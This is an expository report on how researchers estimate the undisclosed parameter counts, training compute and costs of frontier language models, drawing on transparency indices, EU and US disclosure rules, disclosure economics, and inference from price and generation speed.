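# Forecasting what AI developers do not publish: parameter counts and other hidden properties of frontier models

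## Parameter counts and the other numbers that developers withhold

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. Developers used to publish this count, but most developers of the leading closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, now keep it secret, along with the computation, data and money that went into training. Researchers, forecasters and prediction-market traders therefore estimate these numbers from what a provider charges, how fast the text arrives, which obscure facts a model gets right, how many chips a company bought, and leaks.

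OpenAI went from publishing these numbers to withholding them in less than three years. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and gave its size, 175 billion parameters, in the abstract. The paper also listed the number of layers, the layer width and the learning rate for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI showed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss (its error at predicting text) from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but it rescaled the chart's compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. The chart therefore shows the smaller models' compute only as a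 fraction of GPT-4's, without giving the absolute amount for any of them.

### Total and active parameters

Most parameters sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, so we can count them by multiplying each matrix's rows by its columns. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) whose developers added 32,000 entries to its vocabulary. Each entry has a row of 2,688 numbers in each of two matrices, so the change added 2 × 32,000 × 2,688 = 172,032,000 parameters.

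In a dense model such as GPT-3, every token passes through essentially the whole network, so one parameter count describes the model's size well enough. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in a layer with a set of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a small number of them. Describing such a model's size therefore requires both the number of parameters it stores (total parameters) and the number it uses to process one token (active parameters).

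A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, reports that its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, a ratio of about 33. The gap exists because each token uses only a few of the experts in the model's expert layers. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model has 384 routed experts, six of which process each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active.

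Whether "the size" should mean the total or the active parameter count depends on the purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. It does as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but the machine has to hold all 47 billion in memory, and the capacity to store knowledge also grows with the total. (The name suggests 56 billion parameters, but the experts share the rest of the network. The two published counts imply about 5.7 billion parameters per expert and 1.7 billion shared.) Estimates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size based on generation speed and on remembered facts could therefore differ by a factor of 30 and both be right. An estimate for a model of this kind is close to useless unless it states which count it refers to.

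Published counts also depend on conventions. The Indic model has 31.75 billion parameters in total. Under NVIDIA's convention, which excludes the input embedding (the matrix that turns tokens into numbers), 3.31 billion of these are active. Including the embedding raises the active count by 13%, to 3.75 billion. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis gives 1.6 trillion for the April 2026 preview and 1.7 trillion for the August release, to which DeepSeek attached a module that speeds up generation. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the August release at 1.65 trillion. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty about closed models, but they would decide a bet on whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds 1.65 trillion.

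### What one product name covers

A model name has rarely referred to only one model, so "GPT-6" may not have a single parameter count. All eight models in the 2020 GPT-3 paper are called GPT-3, starting with GPT-3 Small at 125 million parameters, and the name alone means the largest only by convention.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a system of models rather than a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. Once a user hit a usage limit, "mini" versions took over. The card uses six model labels, but these need not correspond to six sets of parameters, because gpt-5-thinking-pro is the ordinary thinking model in a setting that uses more parallel computation.

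These arrangements also change. OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan on 11 December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By autumn 2026, the menu entry "GPT-6" covered two models. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that GPT-6 Sol answers at every effort level from Instant to Extra High, GPT-6 Astra answers at Pro, and ChatGPT may continue with another model when a user reaches a limit. GPT-6 therefore has no single parameter count unless Sol and Astra are the same size. A reply may also come from a model the user did not select. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 triggers a safety check, an Opus model may answer instead, with a notice to the user.

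Software developers who want a model that stays the same ask for a snapshot, meaning one fixed set of parameter values. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one snapshot for as long as the ID exists, while short aliases for its older models point to whichever dated snapshot is newest. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can still change, so its behaviour may shift slightly even though its parameters don't. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that it deliberately moves between snapshots. In its *Changelog* entry of 24 November 2026, it pointed the name to a new snapshot and announced regular further updates. Two people who probe "chat-latest" a month apart may therefore be measuring different models, and could reasonably report different sizes.

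A model may also be distilled, meaning that it is trained to match the outputs of another existing model, usually a larger one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thought it likely that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from bigger models. If so, a true rumour about the bigger model's size could easily be misapplied to the released model. Distillation does not always produce a smaller model, however. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them all, and the parameter counts it publishes are for that final model.

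### Compute, tokens and cost

Besides a model's parameter count, the hidden numbers that outsiders want to know include its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP), the number of training tokens, and the cost of training. The cost depends on the hardware as well as the compute, and on whether one counts only the final training run or also the experiments and salaries behind it.

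Erdil notes that training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so anyone who knows two of the three can estimate the third. DeepSeek published its token counts, 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash. By this rule, V4-Pro needed about 3.9 times as much pre-training compute as V4-Flash. An outsider who knew only the total parameter counts and wrongly used them in place of active parameters would have estimated 5.8 times.

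Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives two reasons to estimate the parameter counts of closed models. First, when a closed model beats an open one, nobody can tell whether its developer found a better method, used better data or just built a much larger model unless they know the sizes of both. The second reason is economic. The parameter count tightly bounds the computation and memory needed to serve a model, and therefore its price and speed. Nikolić suspects that developers keep the count secret partly for this second reason, because customers cannot check what a model costs to run without it.

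### Estimates of hidden facts and forecasts of events

Erdil's December 2024 article makes two different kinds of claim about model size. He put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, which is an estimate of an existing fact, since OpenAI had already trained the model. He also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about 60% that frontier sizes would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over three years. Those are forecasts, because the outcomes depended on decisions that companies had yet to make.

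Time usually settles a forecast of an event, but it may not settle the 80% forecast. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count, so the forecast would have no official answer even if developers published the count for every later model. Erdil works with 1.8 trillion, a figure that is not in OpenAI's report.

The remaining kind of statement is a forecast of whether the developer will publish the number at all. This depends more on legal advice, competition and habit than on the model itself, and it is easy to confuse with an estimate of the number. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70% likely that a closed model has more than a trillion total parameters, and 5% likely that its developer will publish the count by the end of next year. If the two are independent, the chance that the developer will publish a count above a trillion by then is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. A reader who took the 3.5% for an estimate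 of the model's size would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thinks the model is small. The two are probably not quite independent, since a company that publishes a number it had withheld is likely to have a reason, perhaps that the number makes it look efficient.

### Logarithms, fold error, intervals and calibration

Estimators nearly always work with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, partly because the counts vary so widely. On a metre-long ruler running from zero to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the smallest model in the same family would sit 0.7 millimetres from the left end, and the next one up at 2 millimetres. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 billion is as long as the step from 1 to 2 trillion.

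Ratios are also what people care about. Nikolić points out that a 30-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion one cost about the same to run and have much the same capacity, and that gaps of 40% or 60% and upwards are the ones that change how a comparison should read. There is a statistical reason as well. Capability improves roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so Nikolić condenses each model's text outputs into a score *z* and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the size θ:

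$$\ln \theta = Bz + c$$

Each extra point of *z* then multiplies the estimated size by the same factor, $e^B$, so an error in the score also multiplies the estimate instead of adding a fixed number of parameters. On this logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters is about 316 billion, well below the ordinary average of 550 billion.

The natural measure of a miss on this scale is the fold error, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low:

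$$\text{fold error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{truth}}, \frac{\text{truth}}{\text{estimate}}\right)$$

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, so guesses of 800 billion and 3.2 trillion both have a fold error of 2. A perfect guess has a fold error of 1. Measuring error as a difference in parameters would make underestimates look better than they are, because the low guess misses by 800 billion and the high guess by 1.6 trillion.

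A single guess doesn't show how reliable it is. Erdil wrote that his estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which suggests a range from 100 to 400 billion but not how likely the true count is to fall within it. A prediction interval gives both a range and that probability. For example, a forecaster whose best guess is 1 trillion, and who is 90% sure of being within a factor of 3, has a 90% prediction interval from about 333 billion to 3 trillion. The upper end is further from the guess in absolute terms, but both ends differ from it by a factor of 3.

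Calibration is the match between such stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. If a forecaster gives 90% intervals for 20 models and the real counts later come out, about 18 should fall inside. If only 11 do, the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. Good calibration alone is cheap, since an interval from one million to one quadrillion parameters will practically never miss, so the width matters as well. (Nikolić, like many engineers, also uses "calibrated" for a curve adjusted to models of known size. That is fitting, and a well-fitted curve can still come with intervals that are far too narrow.)

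Forecasters need true values to check their calibration, and developers of closed models do not publish them. Forecasters can test their methods on open-weight models, where anyone can count the parameters. But the error rates they find may not carry over to closed models if the two groups differ in architecture, training data or distillation, and developers keep much of that information secret too.

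## What developers disclose, and to whom

### Who publishes a model's size

A developer that releases a model's weights (the parameter values) cannot keep the model's size secret. DeepSeek gives total and active parameter counts for V4, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, did the same for Kimi K2 in 2025 (1 trillion total, 32 billion active). Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Xiaomi and Alibaba have also launched trillion-parameter models. One of these, Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max-Preview of September 2025, is closed, so Alibaba chose to disclose its rough size. Chang gives only an unattributed estimate of "trillions" for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

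The leading US developers publish much less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes, training duration or training code for several of the most resource-intensive systems. According to Fudan University's summary of the survey, developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code and made only four fully open-source. These figures don't measure disclosure of parameter counts, which a developer can publish without releasing code.

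According to United Nations University's summary, the survey also found that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute kept rising. The steady counts are weak evidence that frontier models have stopped growing, because the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models no longer report parameter counts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies, each for one flagship model, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The table below shows the percentages that each language-model developer satisfied, separately for the four indicators on model information and the nine on compute.

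| Developer and model | Weights released | Model information | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 75% | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 75% | 22% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 75% | 22% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 75% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | 0% | 11% |
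| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 0% | 11% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 0% | 11% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0% | 0% |

One model-information indicator asks for the model's basic properties, including its size. The totals in the index imply that the top six developers in the table satisfied it and nobody else did. Anthropic's single point must be for stating which other models Claude 4 derives from. (Failing the indicator doesn't quite prove that a company withheld the size, because it also requires the architecture, the components and the types of input and output.)

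Disclosure seems to depend at least as much on how a company releases a particular model as on which company it is. Mistral became known for open-weight models, but it scored zero in both areas for Medium 3, which is closed. Meta's score covers only Llama 4, not any closed model it offers. Writer, which sells to businesses, is the exception among the closed developers because it disclosed both size and compute.

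Compute is harder to find, since only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that developers say least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did publish the size of their training data, so outsiders can use Erdil's rule to estimate their compute roughly.

IBM and Writer were also the only developers to disclose what their models cost. IBM reported $10 million for Granite 3 8B, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run. Writer reported $7–8 million, about $6 million of it for compute. These figures show how much a reported cost depends on what it includes, but both models are cheap by frontier standards, and the ratios may not hold for a model that cost a hundred times as much.

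### Is disclosure declining?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, reflecting both worse behaviour by developers and a harder test. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter.

Other evidence points more clearly to a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised questions. Even a timely model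 card might not have revealed the model's size. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally omit essential information about the model itself.

### What the European Union requires

Developers may have to give a regulator information that they do not publish. The EU AI Act's *Article 53*, in force since 2 August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the number of parameters and the computational resources used in training. *Annex XII* lists what providers must tell downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. That list includes "the architecture and number of parameters" but not training compute.

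The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance, turns these lists into a form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* sets a different precision for each recipient:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
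| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Size of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, at least one significant figure | A range of months | Nothing |

Two significant figures would be very accurate compared with outside estimates, since rounding alone gives a fold error of at most about 1.05. The eight ranges are much less useful. The highest is "more than 1 trillion", so a downstream provider would see the same entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, as for a model ten times as large. The form has no line for active parameters, but it has one for the computation used in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to be reported to at least two significant figures. The AI Office and national authorities could use this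 figure, which downstream providers do not get, to work out the computation per token and then estimate the active parameter count.

Annex XII of the Act says "number of parameters", but the form gives downstream providers only a range. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a downstream provider could perhaps argue that the Act entitles it to the actual number.

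Even the AI Office does not automatically receive any of this. The provider must have the documentation ready when it puts the model on the EU market, and must keep old versions for ten years. To see it, the AI Office must make a request that states the legal basis and purpose and covers only items strictly necessary for its work at that time. The AI Office may therefore never have seen a given model's parameter count. If it has, Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Code applies the same duty to everyone who receives information from the form. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation but does not require it.

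As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU AI Act still binds these developers, but they can choose another way of documenting their models. The Act exempts some open-source models from the documentation duties, but not those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include parameter count, dataset size and training compute.

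The Commission may be able to check the numbers a provider reports. An implementing regulation of 2026, published on EUR-Lex, lets it demand access to a model for evaluation, including access to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. Someone with that access could presumably count the parameters. But the few officials entitled to this information are forbidden to share it, so the European rules do little to help outside forecasters.

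### California, New York, securities filings and courts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a new frontier model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use when they release it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require a parameter count or a compute figure. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years.

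SB 53 can still reveal a little about compute, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. If a developer says it is publishing a report because the law requires one for that model, it confirms that training compute exceeded that threshold. The inference fails if the developer publishes such reports for all its models.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow the Californian law closely, uses the same compute threshold. Its main requirements cover safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not appear to require developers to disclose parameter counts either.

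Securities filings and lawsuits sometimes force companies to disclose information, but neither reliably reveals a model's size. US securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can describe its products and its spending on computing without giving a model's parameter count. In a lawsuit, a party that must hand over technical details can ask the judge to seal them. A parameter count in either kind of document would deserve far more weight than a leaked one, because false statements there carry legal penalties.

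### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details. Competition is the easier reason to defend for a parameter count. A rival who learns the size of a model with known performance can tell that a model of that size can perform that well, and roughly what it would cost to copy. Customers who knew the count could also bargain harder over the price. Wan and colleagues suggest that heavy investment has led companies to treat compute as a competitive advantage worth hiding. They attribute secrecy about training data to copyright lawsuits, which make disclosure risky.

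The security argument looks weaker. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they withhold other things. If a company can describe its security measures in public, disclosing a parameter count seems unlikely to help a thief much. The safety argument is that publishing a successful recipe speeds up everyone else. This is the competition argument with a public interest added, and it applies more to training methods than to a single number.

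Researchers want the numbers to make the comparisons that Nikolić describes, reproduce results, and check developers' claims about safety. Wan and colleagues argue that training cost is essential for judging whether these companies can earn back what they spend, and very difficult to estimate from outside. Regulators also need compute figures, at least to know which models their thresholds cover.

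Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that disclosure is mainly a matter of organisational choice, since IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, compute and other inputs while Mistral satisfied none. This is only partly convincing, because the spread shows that disclosure is possible but not that every company would lose equally by it. IBM published the cost of a $10 million model that is not generally seen as a rival to GPT or Claude, so it gave away much less than OpenAI would have.

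### Does silence mean that the number is bad?

According to an economic argument known as unraveling, sellers cannot gain by hiding information because buyers will assume the worst. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each present a version. If the argument held for AI models, a forecaster could treat a company's silence as evidence about a model's size.

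Suppose buyers think that a closed model has 1, 2, 3 or 4 trillion parameters with equal probability, and that they pay more for larger models. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average, 2.5 trillion, so developers with 3 or 4 trillion do better by revealing their number. Buyers then know that a silent developer has 1 or 2 trillion and assume 1.5, so the developer with 2 trillion reveals its number too. Only the developer with 1 trillion stays silent, and buyers can infer its number from that.

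The leading closed developers haven't unraveled in this way, so at least one premise must fail. The premise that the seller knows the answer holds, because a developer knows how many parameters its own model has. The other premises are more doubtful.

When a developer's audiences disagree about whether a larger model is better, its silence about parameter count does not show whether the count is high or low, because any number would displease some of them. Chang describes parameter count as a primary measure of a model's capabilities. Where customers and investors share that view, a developer has reason to announce that it has passed a trillion parameters, as Alibaba did. But a business that pays by the token can test a model's answers and see its price, so it may not care about size, or may prefer a smaller model because the price has more room to fall. An investor may also read a large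 count as a sign of thin profit margins.

Benchmark results make a good comparison because nearly everyone agrees that higher scores are better. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published evaluations of their models' capabilities, while 6 satisfied the indicator covering size. We would expect this pattern if unraveling works for capability but not for parameter counts, although companies also choose which benchmarks to publish.

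The argument also requires that buyers can check a disclosure, or at least that sellers cannot lie. Anyone can verify the size of an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model have no such check, so an announcement of 3 trillion parameters would earn only as much credit as the company's reputation and its fear of legal trouble can support. (The same is true of benchmarks to a lesser degree. Only two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their results, but customers can at least run tests of their own.)

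Cost probably does the most damage. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that unraveling stops partway when disclosure is expensive, and a simple case shows why. Let the value that buyers would put on a model if they knew the truth be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost the developer *c*, for example because it helps rivals. If every developer below some value *t* stays silent, buyers value a silent developer's model at the average of that group, *t*/2. The developer exactly at *t* is indifferent between speaking and staying silent:

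$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2c$$

If disclosure has no cost, everyone discloses. At a cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% stay silent, and silence is still bad news. At 0.5 or above, nobody discloses, so silence carries no information. The leading closed developers may well be in that last position, because disclosure would give their rivals valuable information and most of their customers can judge the product without knowing the model's size.

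Disclosure may also harm some developers more than others. If a model performs well with surprisingly few parameters, rivals would learn from the published count that a cheaper approach exists, so its developer has more to lose than the developer of a model that is simply huge. A developer might therefore withhold a count because its model is unusually efficient, which many people would regard as good news.

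Finally, buyers have to notice silence and punish it. When nearly all the leading closed developers are silent, no single company stands out. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Buyers can also infer less from silence when it is a standing policy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in 2023, so its silence about a new model mostly reflects a policy that predates the model.

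When a company doesn't disclose a model's size, a forecaster should update only to the extent that silence is more likely for one size than for another. Suppose a company would stay silent with probability 98% if its model had fewer than a trillion parameters, and 95% if it had more. A forecaster who started at 50% for the smaller model should move only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or 50.8%. A change in a company's habits is more informative, as when AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, but even then the reason may be a new legal department rather than a figure the company finds embarrassing.

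## Estimating size from price and generation speed

### The limit set by memory bandwidth

A developer that keeps a model's size secret still has to sell access to it, so anyone can look up the price and time the replies. Speed depends on size because the chips running the model must copy every active parameter from main memory into their cores for each token. The cores do the arithmetic but can hold only a small fraction of the model at once, so the chips copy in one layer's parameters, multiply the incoming numbers by them, and then do the same for the next layer. Each token depends on the one before it, so each one takes a separate pass through the model. By the time a new pass starts, the later layers have replaced the early ones in the cores, and the chips have to copy everything again.

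For a single user, the copying takes far longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, credits NVIDIA's H100 chip with a memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes a second and 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. At those rates, reading a 16-bit parameter takes about 300 times as long as the two operations that use it. Generation speed for one user therefore has a ceiling:

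$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

Suppose a closed model produces 100 tokens a second on eight chips, each with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. Together the chips can read 26.8 terabytes a second, or 268 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second that each token takes. If each parameter occupies one byte, the model has at most 268 billion active parameters.

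Two common techniques raise this limit, and neither can be detected from the measured speed. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, and at half a byte per parameter the limit doubles to 536 billion. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which also produces one token of its own. If the large model accepts one drafted token per pass, each pass yields two tokens instead of one, and the limit doubles again to about 1.07 trillion. The limit also rises with the number of chips, so 72 chips would allow nine times as many active parameters as eight.

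The formula gives no lower limit. A provider can run a small model slowly, for example to serve more people on the same chips.

Measuring speed also takes care, because a reply's total time includes network delays, queueing and processing the prompt. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, in *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, requested outputs of different lengths and measured the added time per extra token. They repeated each request and kept the fastest run, since queueing can only add time. Their tests in autumn 2022 covered ten models of known size, and heavy load slowed some providers by up to a factor of 2. In raw timings, AI21's J1-Grande, with 17 billion parameters, was often slower than AI21's J1-Jumbo, with 178 billion, so ranking the two by raw speed could have put their sizes in the wrong order.

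### What separates price from cost

Price seems to offer a second route to size, since a provider has to pay for the chip time that each token takes. But chips can serve many users at once. They read each parameter once per pass and apply it to every user's text in the batch. For a dense model on one chip and with short prompts, Erdil writes the chip time per token as

$$\text{chip-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

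where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *b* the number of users in the batch, *B* the memory bandwidth and *C* the operations per second. The first term is the reading time, shared among the users, and the second is the arithmetic, which nobody can share. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters, the two are equal at about 300 users. Up to that point, doubling the number of users halves the cost per token without slowing anyone down.

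A provider handling many requests at once can sell the same model for much less than one handling few. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests on the same type of chip rose from 8 to 48.

Long conversations add a cost that users cannot share. The chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in an attention cache (usually called the KV cache), and it must read each user's cache to generate each new token. Erdil calculates that the cache for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, takes about 360 kilobytes per token, so after 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 gigabytes for each new one. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven such users the chips spend longer reading caches than parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the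 cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has far more total parameters, but it compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, and Erdil expects it to be around six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 at this length when speed is not a priority.

Newer chips and lower precision can also make a model cheaper or faster to serve without changing its parameter count. Erdil estimates that each new generation of NVIDIA chips has raised speed at a fixed cost by about 25%. In his model, storing the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.23 and raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $25 for Opus 4.5. The lower price could therefore reflect a smaller model or cheaper serving of a similar one.

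Price also depends on the profit margin. Narayanan and colleagues found that providers charged up to ten times the estimated cost of running a model, although some of the difference presumably paid for training. Erdil found that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips for Llama 3, an open-weight family that many companies compete to serve.

If a company doesn't sell below cost, price still gives an upper limit on active parameters, but a very loose one. Erdil estimates that the arithmetic for a million Llama 3 70B tokens costs about $0.11 on a fully used H100. At that rate, a price of $25 per million tokens would cover the arithmetic for a model with 16 trillion active parameters. With his more realistic estimate of $0.70, the limit is 2.5 trillion.

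### The December 2024 estimate of GPT-4o

In December 2024, Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, combined price and speed to argue that frontier models had shrunk since GPT-4. These were his figures:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (assumed) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 | – |
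| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |

GPT-4o was about two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at a third of the price. Erdil used an internal Epoch model to estimate the speed and cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on NVIDIA's H200 chips, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. A copy about an eighth of the original size matched GPT-4o best, although the match depended on the markup he assumed. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, an eighth is 225 billion, so he estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion, give or take a factor of 2.

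The argument that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller than the original GPT-4 depended more on the markup. Erdil thought a very well optimised setup might be able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but only without profit. He assumed Anthropic charged well above cost, and so concluded that Sonnet had to be a good deal smaller.

Open-weight models made the argument more believable. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, with 123 and 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index, so a model didn't need 1.8 trillion parameters to beat it. Developers also had a reason to make their models smaller. After ChatGPT's success, serving models took up a growing share of their spending, and a small model trained on more data is cheaper to serve than a large one of the same ability.

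The claim that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4 is better supported than the figure of 200 billion. Any error in GPT-4's assumed size carries over to that figure, which also assumes that the comparison models are GPT-4 scaled down in proportion. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 did, a larger total would fit the same speed and price. Erdil's factor of 2 looks too narrow to cover that possibility.

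### Epoch's 2025 model of inference economics

In June 2025, Erdil published a full model of serving costs, which Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* summarizes in plain language. The model divides the time for one pass into arithmetic, reading memory, sending data between chips, and latency, which is a fixed delay for each operation however little data is involved. It then searches through numbers of chips, batch sizes and ways of dividing up the work to find the lowest cost at each speed.

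Latency is why a provider can't make a model arbitrarily fast by adding chips. When several chips share a layer, they have to combine their results before going on. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, a dense model running on *n* chips takes

$$\text{time per token} = 2Lrh\left(\sqrt{n}-1\right) + \frac{pN}{nB}$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer (four) and *h* the delay per hop between chips (about a microsecond). More chips shorten the second term, the reading time, but lengthen the first. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the best number is 26 H100s. Reading the parameters then takes 1.6 milliseconds and the exchanges take 2.6, so the model can produce about 234 tokens a second. The bandwidth formula alone would allow more than 600.

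Size estimates that assume bandwidth is the bottleneck will therefore often be wrong. According to the bandwidth formula, halving the precision would double the speed, but in Erdil's simple model it raises the maximum speed by only about 26%. Groq's chips have up to 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth but generated text only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider using NVIDIA hardware.

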